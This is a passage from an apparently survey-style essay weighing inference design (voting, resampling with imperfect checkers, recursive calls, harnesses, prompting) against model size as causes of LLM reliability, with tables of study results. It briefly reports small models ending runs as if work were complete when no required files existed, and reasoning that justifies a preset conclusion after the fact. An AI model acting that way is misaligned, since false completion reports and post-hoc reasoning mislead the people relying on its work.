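| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Voting removes random errors but not errors that the votes share. In the last column, no number of votes can match a single call to a model that is right 95% of the time. Voting also makes the final answer more likely to be wrong on any question where the model's most likely output is wrong. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam* were repeated on every attempt, so voting over identical prompts would fix few of them.

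Where errors are close to independent, voting can make a system far more reliable than a single call. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested a system called MAKER on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. A model that was right on 99.99% of moves would still make about 105 mistakes. MAKER made none, using this procedure:

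1. It gives each move to a separate call. *LEAD* (2026) explains the benefit of this kind of isolation: a call that sees only the current position of the disks can't inherit errors from earlier reasoning.
2. It samples answers for that move until one answer is k votes ahead of the others.
3. It discards responses that show signs of trouble before counting them.

Suppose each sample is right 99% of the time and every wrong sample proposes the same wrong move. The chance that the wrong move wins is about (0.01/0.99)^k. The system has a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error when k = 3, and a 99% chance when k = 4.

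The method depends on the task dividing into small steps that a model can usually get right. A question about an obscure person doesn't divide this way, and if a model has learned a wrong date, that date will win the vote.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Instead of voting, a system can generate answers until one passes a check. If the check never accepts a wrong answer, as with a formal proof checker, extra attempts can only help. But software tests and judge models accept some wrong answers, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that these errors limit accuracy however many answers the system generates.

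Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 30% of the time, a faulty program that passes the tests 10% of the time, and a program that fails them 60% of the time. Sampling until a program passes gives a correct one with probability 30/(30 + 10), or 75%, however many attempts the system makes. With this method, the weak model can't match a stronger model that gets 80% right on the first attempt.

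Stroebl and colleagues compared weaker and stronger models on two sets of programming problems that have both basic and more thorough tests. Among programs that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

Extra attempts can also make results worse when wrong answers are harmful. Problems that need many attempts tend to be harder, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be faulty. Once the researchers subtracted a penalty for faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10 and sometimes zero. In the example above, if a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, each accepted program has an expected value of 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25, and not using the model would be better.

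The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic. It would also apply to a system that regenerates an answer until a judge approves its citations, if the judge sometimes accepts a source that doesn't support the claim.

### Recursive calls on long inputs

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system for handling long documents that stores the prompt outside the model's context. The model writes code to search and divide the text, and calls itself on short excerpts. The system could process inputs more than ten times longer than the model's context window. With GPT-5, it scored a median of 26% higher than a system that summarizes earlier text to make room, and 13% higher than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at a comparable cost.

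Those figures compare inference designs for one model, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also gives a comparison across sizes. It reports that the smaller GPT-5 mini, when called recursively, outperformed plain GPT-5 on difficult long-context tests and cost less per query. OpenAI hasn't published either model's parameter count. Zhang and colleagues also post-trained an open Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to work recursively, and it came close to plain GPT-5 on three tasks. Part of that model's gain came from the new parameter values.

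In both comparisons, only the smaller model uses the better inference design. The results show that design can make up for a difference in size. They don't show that size stops mattering when both models use the same design, because GPT-5 also improves with recursion.

### The software around a model

Models carry out long tasks inside a harness, also called a scaffold, the software that builds the prompts, provides tools and determines when the work ends. Several studies from 2026 ran many models in many harnesses and calculated how much of the variation in scores the choice of model and the choice of harness each explained.

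*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analyzes 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Most of the models ran in only one harness, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the harness's. The table therefore uses only a subset of 35 runs, in which each model ran in at least two harnesses and each harness was used with at least two models. It also includes the paper's results for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and results from *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026). *MedicalHarness* tested five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each.

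| Tasks | Model | Harness | Particular pairing | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 14% | 5% | Included in pairing |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% | Included in pairing |
| Medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The model matters several times as much as the harness in every row. But the SWE-bench figures are imprecise, and the harness share there could plausibly be from 2% to 39%. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a similar ratio in 60,112 answers to safety tests, where the choice of model explained 1.5% of the variation and the choice of harness 0.5%. Both shares are small because the analysis used individual answers, which vary mostly with the question and by chance.

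However, "model" in these studies covers training as well as size. In all five harnesses, the largest model in the medical study, with 120 billion parameters, did worse than a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about long patient histories. How much parameter count explains is unknown, and it may be much less than "model" explains.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, come closer to isolating the effect of model size. They ran small models in five harnesses on 18 tasks that required producing files, and scored each result from 0 to 1. Three of the models belong to the Qwen3.5 family.

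| Harness | 0.75 billion | 1.9 billion | 4.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| pi | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| goose | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| OpenCode | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

In Mingbird, the smallest model scored higher than the 1.9-billion-parameter model did in any other harness, though two repeats of the smallest model's test gave lower scores of 0.50 and 0.43. The harness accounts for 53% of the variation in these 15 averages, and size accounts for 39%. But mini-SWE-agent requires a reply format that the small models could rarely follow. Without mini-SWE-agent, the harness accounts for 29% and size for 65%. Wang and Huang also built Mingbird themselves, for small models. Without both Mingbird and mini-SWE-agent, the harness accounts for only 5% and size for 92%.

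The shares change this much because they depend on how widely each factor varies. Including one very bad harness makes design look important, and a wider range of sizes would do the same for size. So a claim that design matters as much as size has a definite meaning only if it specifies the designs and sizes compared.

*It's Not the Size* (Cho, 2026) makes a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The study tested three models with 2 billion to 3 billion parameters, so it hardly varied size. A harness that plans, executes, verifies and retries raised a Gemma model's score from 16 of 21 tasks to 20, mainly by retrying three tasks that had run out of time. The same harness lowered a Qwen model's score from 20 to 18. Cho ran each task only once, so chance could explain either change.

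*DeltaScience* (2026) reports a larger effect from inference design than from model choice. On a set of scientific problems scored from 0 to 100, moving the HY4 model to a better harness added 11.0 points, while using HY4 instead of the lighter HY4 Flash added 5.1. This compares only one pair of harnesses with one pair of models, and a different choice of either could reverse the result.

### How much of a harness effect is noise?

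Comparisons of harnesses, as much as tests of order, need a measure of how much results vary between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On 45 hard programming tasks, swapping the harness changed the pass-or-fail result on 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Swapping the model changed it on 26%. On average, changing the harness had no detectable effect beyond run-to-run noise.

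Scores did differ for some pairings of model and harness. With a Qwen model of 27 billion parameters, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently in part because it did not continue responses that hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. Costs varied more than scores, and one model cost three to four times as much to run in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest.

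Other studies report much larger spreads, but these are hard to interpret without reruns. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved one model's score by 27 points on 15 customer-service tasks, but rerunning another model with no changes moved its score by 13 points. A harness can also score low because it is poorly connected to the test rather than poorly designed. Liu and Han note that one harness in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the test and 73.4% with a full one.

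The disagreement between these studies may also reflect the models they used. Liu and Han tested mature harnesses with models that could use all of them. Among very small models, an unsuitable harness can prevent any useful output. In Wang and Huang's experiment, 127 of 357 runs left none of the required files, and 85 of those ended as if the work were complete. Disabling the Mingbird rule that stops a model from repeating the same action lowered the smallest model's score by 0.41 on the 0-to-1 scale. *Pairing Matters* (2026) also found large effects in lightweight coding models. By Wang and Huang's account of that paper, changing the harness moved one model's success rate by up to 44 points.

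Such gains don't necessarily make a model's statements more accurate. Wang and colleagues measured how often models answered separately from how good the answers were, and harness design mostly affected whether models answered at all. In eight of ten comparisons on medical calculation and record-search tasks, scores on questions answered in every harness differed by only 0.02 to 0.06. The share of questions answered differed by up to 0.54.

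### Comparisons on the two failures themselves

A few experiments allow size and design to be compared on order-sensitivity or false answers. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, with the names in both orders. They also asked for each river's length separately. The lengths the models gave implied the right answer more often than the models chose it when asked directly, so many errors did not come from missing knowledge.

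The order of the names was the strongest shortcut tested. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters was nearly twice as likely to be right when the correct river appeared in the position it favored. Larger models compared the rivers more accurately, but not always because they gave more accurate lengths. Two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, gave more accurate lengths than some much larger models but still did worse on the comparisons.

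Letting the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points and narrowed the gap between sizes. The larger models therefore did better on this task partly because they made better use of existing knowledge, and reasoning gave the smaller models some of the same benefit. The answers were still not fully consistent with the figures. In some responses, the written reasoning began with a conclusion and added numbers afterward to support it.

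Design had a larger effect in the position-bias test by Li, Li and colleagues. Telling the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason step by step narrowed its accuracy gap between positions more than switching to direct answers from the 32-billion-parameter version did. The small model would probably also need less computation, since with a 150-token question it could write about 2,700 tokens of reasoning before using as much as the larger model's direct answer. The larger model with reasoning still had the smallest gap.

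Inference design also mattered more than model choice in Earn an Honest Dollar's test of invented values on web pages. Allowing the models to leave a blank prevented more than 20 errors in both GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, while switching between the models changed the count by only one or two. The two models' sizes are not public, so this compares design with commercial tier rather than size.

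Recall of obscure facts is different, because Li's results show it improving with size, and no instruction can replace a missing fact.

### Help that stops helping

A design that improves a weak model can harm a stronger one. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, calls this a "prompting inversion". Khan used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to compare a simple instruction to reason step by step with a longer prompt that told the model to use only the numbers in the problem and no common sense.

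| Model | Problems | Step by step | With added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 96.4% | 94.0% |

In one problem, a host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come. The right number is 12 bags. With the simple instruction, GPT-4o reduced the 16 guests to 12 and then multiplied by 0.75 again, which gave 9. The added rules prevented this second reduction. Khan found that the same rules caused errors on GPT-5 by making the model read problems too literally.

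The loss on GPT-5 is better established than the gains on the other models, because it amounts to about 31 problems, while the gain on GPT-4o is only 4. Khan ran each problem once. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, so the result applies to successive models, not to parameter count specifically.

Newer models can also need less support because training has taught them to reason and use tools. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the problems in the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in Anthropic's own harness. Claude Opus 4.7 later solved 82.0% in mini-SWE-agent. The newer model with little support did far better than the older model with more, though the scores come from different reports and aren't a controlled comparison.

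Training can also make a model dependent on a particular design. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records of work in one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested whether more capable models depend less on their harness. Starace predicted beforehand that they would. Five models attempted general assistant tasks in three harnesses. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst harness for two Claude models.

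| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 points | 20 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 points | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without runs hit by a software fault | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held for Opus on the easier tasks, where a strong model has little room to improve. It failed on the harder tasks once Starace excluded the faulty runs, because Opus gained more from the more structured harnesses than the other two Claude models did. The simplest harness also had a different set of tools, so structure may not explain the whole gain.

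*Beyond the Model* (2026) compared two harnesses across ten open models, and its results also depended on the kind of task. According to Wang and Huang, it found that as models became more capable, the more elaborate harness helped less with repairing reported bugs but more with open-ended programming.

### Is inference design a separate determinant?

The case for treating inference design as a separate determinant of reliability needs three premises:

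1. Changing the design changes reliability while size stays fixed.
2. Increasing size does not produce the same change.
3. The effect of design persists as models grow.

Experiments on fixed models show that inference design can change reliability without any change in model size. Web search halved one model's rate of unsupported claims, and permission to abstain greatly reduced invented values. Liu and Han's harness swaps show that not every design change matters.

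Whether size could produce the same change depends on the failure. Set-Based Prompting guarantees that the order of marked options has no effect, and no model in the studies above achieved this through size alone. Retrieval can supply a fact that appeared after training ended, which a model of any size would lack. But in mathematics, voting, search or a larger model can each raise a system's score, so design and size are substitutes and the choice between them depends mainly on cost.

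The weakest evidence is on whether the effects of inference design persist as models grow. An architectural guarantee about order should hold at any size, and models of any size should still need to be given new facts. But detailed prompting rules lost their benefit with the move to GPT-5, and harness studies report conflicting trends. Recent flagship models still depend on at least some settings. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was less consistent when its reasoning was reduced. Nobody has measured how one design affects order-sensitivity or grounding failures across a wide range of sizes in a single model family, with noise subtracted.

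Inference design can be a separate determinant of error rates even if its benefit depends on the model. Suppose a better design lowers a small model's error rate from 40% to 30% and a large model's from 20% to 10%. The benefit is 10 percentage points at both sizes, so the effects of design and size are independent on that scale. If the rates instead fall from 40% to 20% and from 10% to 9%, design still matters at both sizes, but its benefit depends on the model. The evidence better fits a benefit that depends on the model. In Snell and colleagues' comparison, extra computation helped where the small model already had some success, and in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, the ceiling on resampling was lower for weaker models. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also treat training and inference as interdependent.

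Inference design and model size can have separate effects without mattering equally. For the web-page test and for position bias in the small Qwen3 model, a single instruction did more than a larger or more expensive model. For recall of obscure facts without documents, size has the clearer effect. In the harness studies, the model usually has a larger effect than the harness, but only Wang and Huang's Qwen results come close to separating parameter count from training. In those results, whether size or harness has the larger effect reverses when one harness is excluded.
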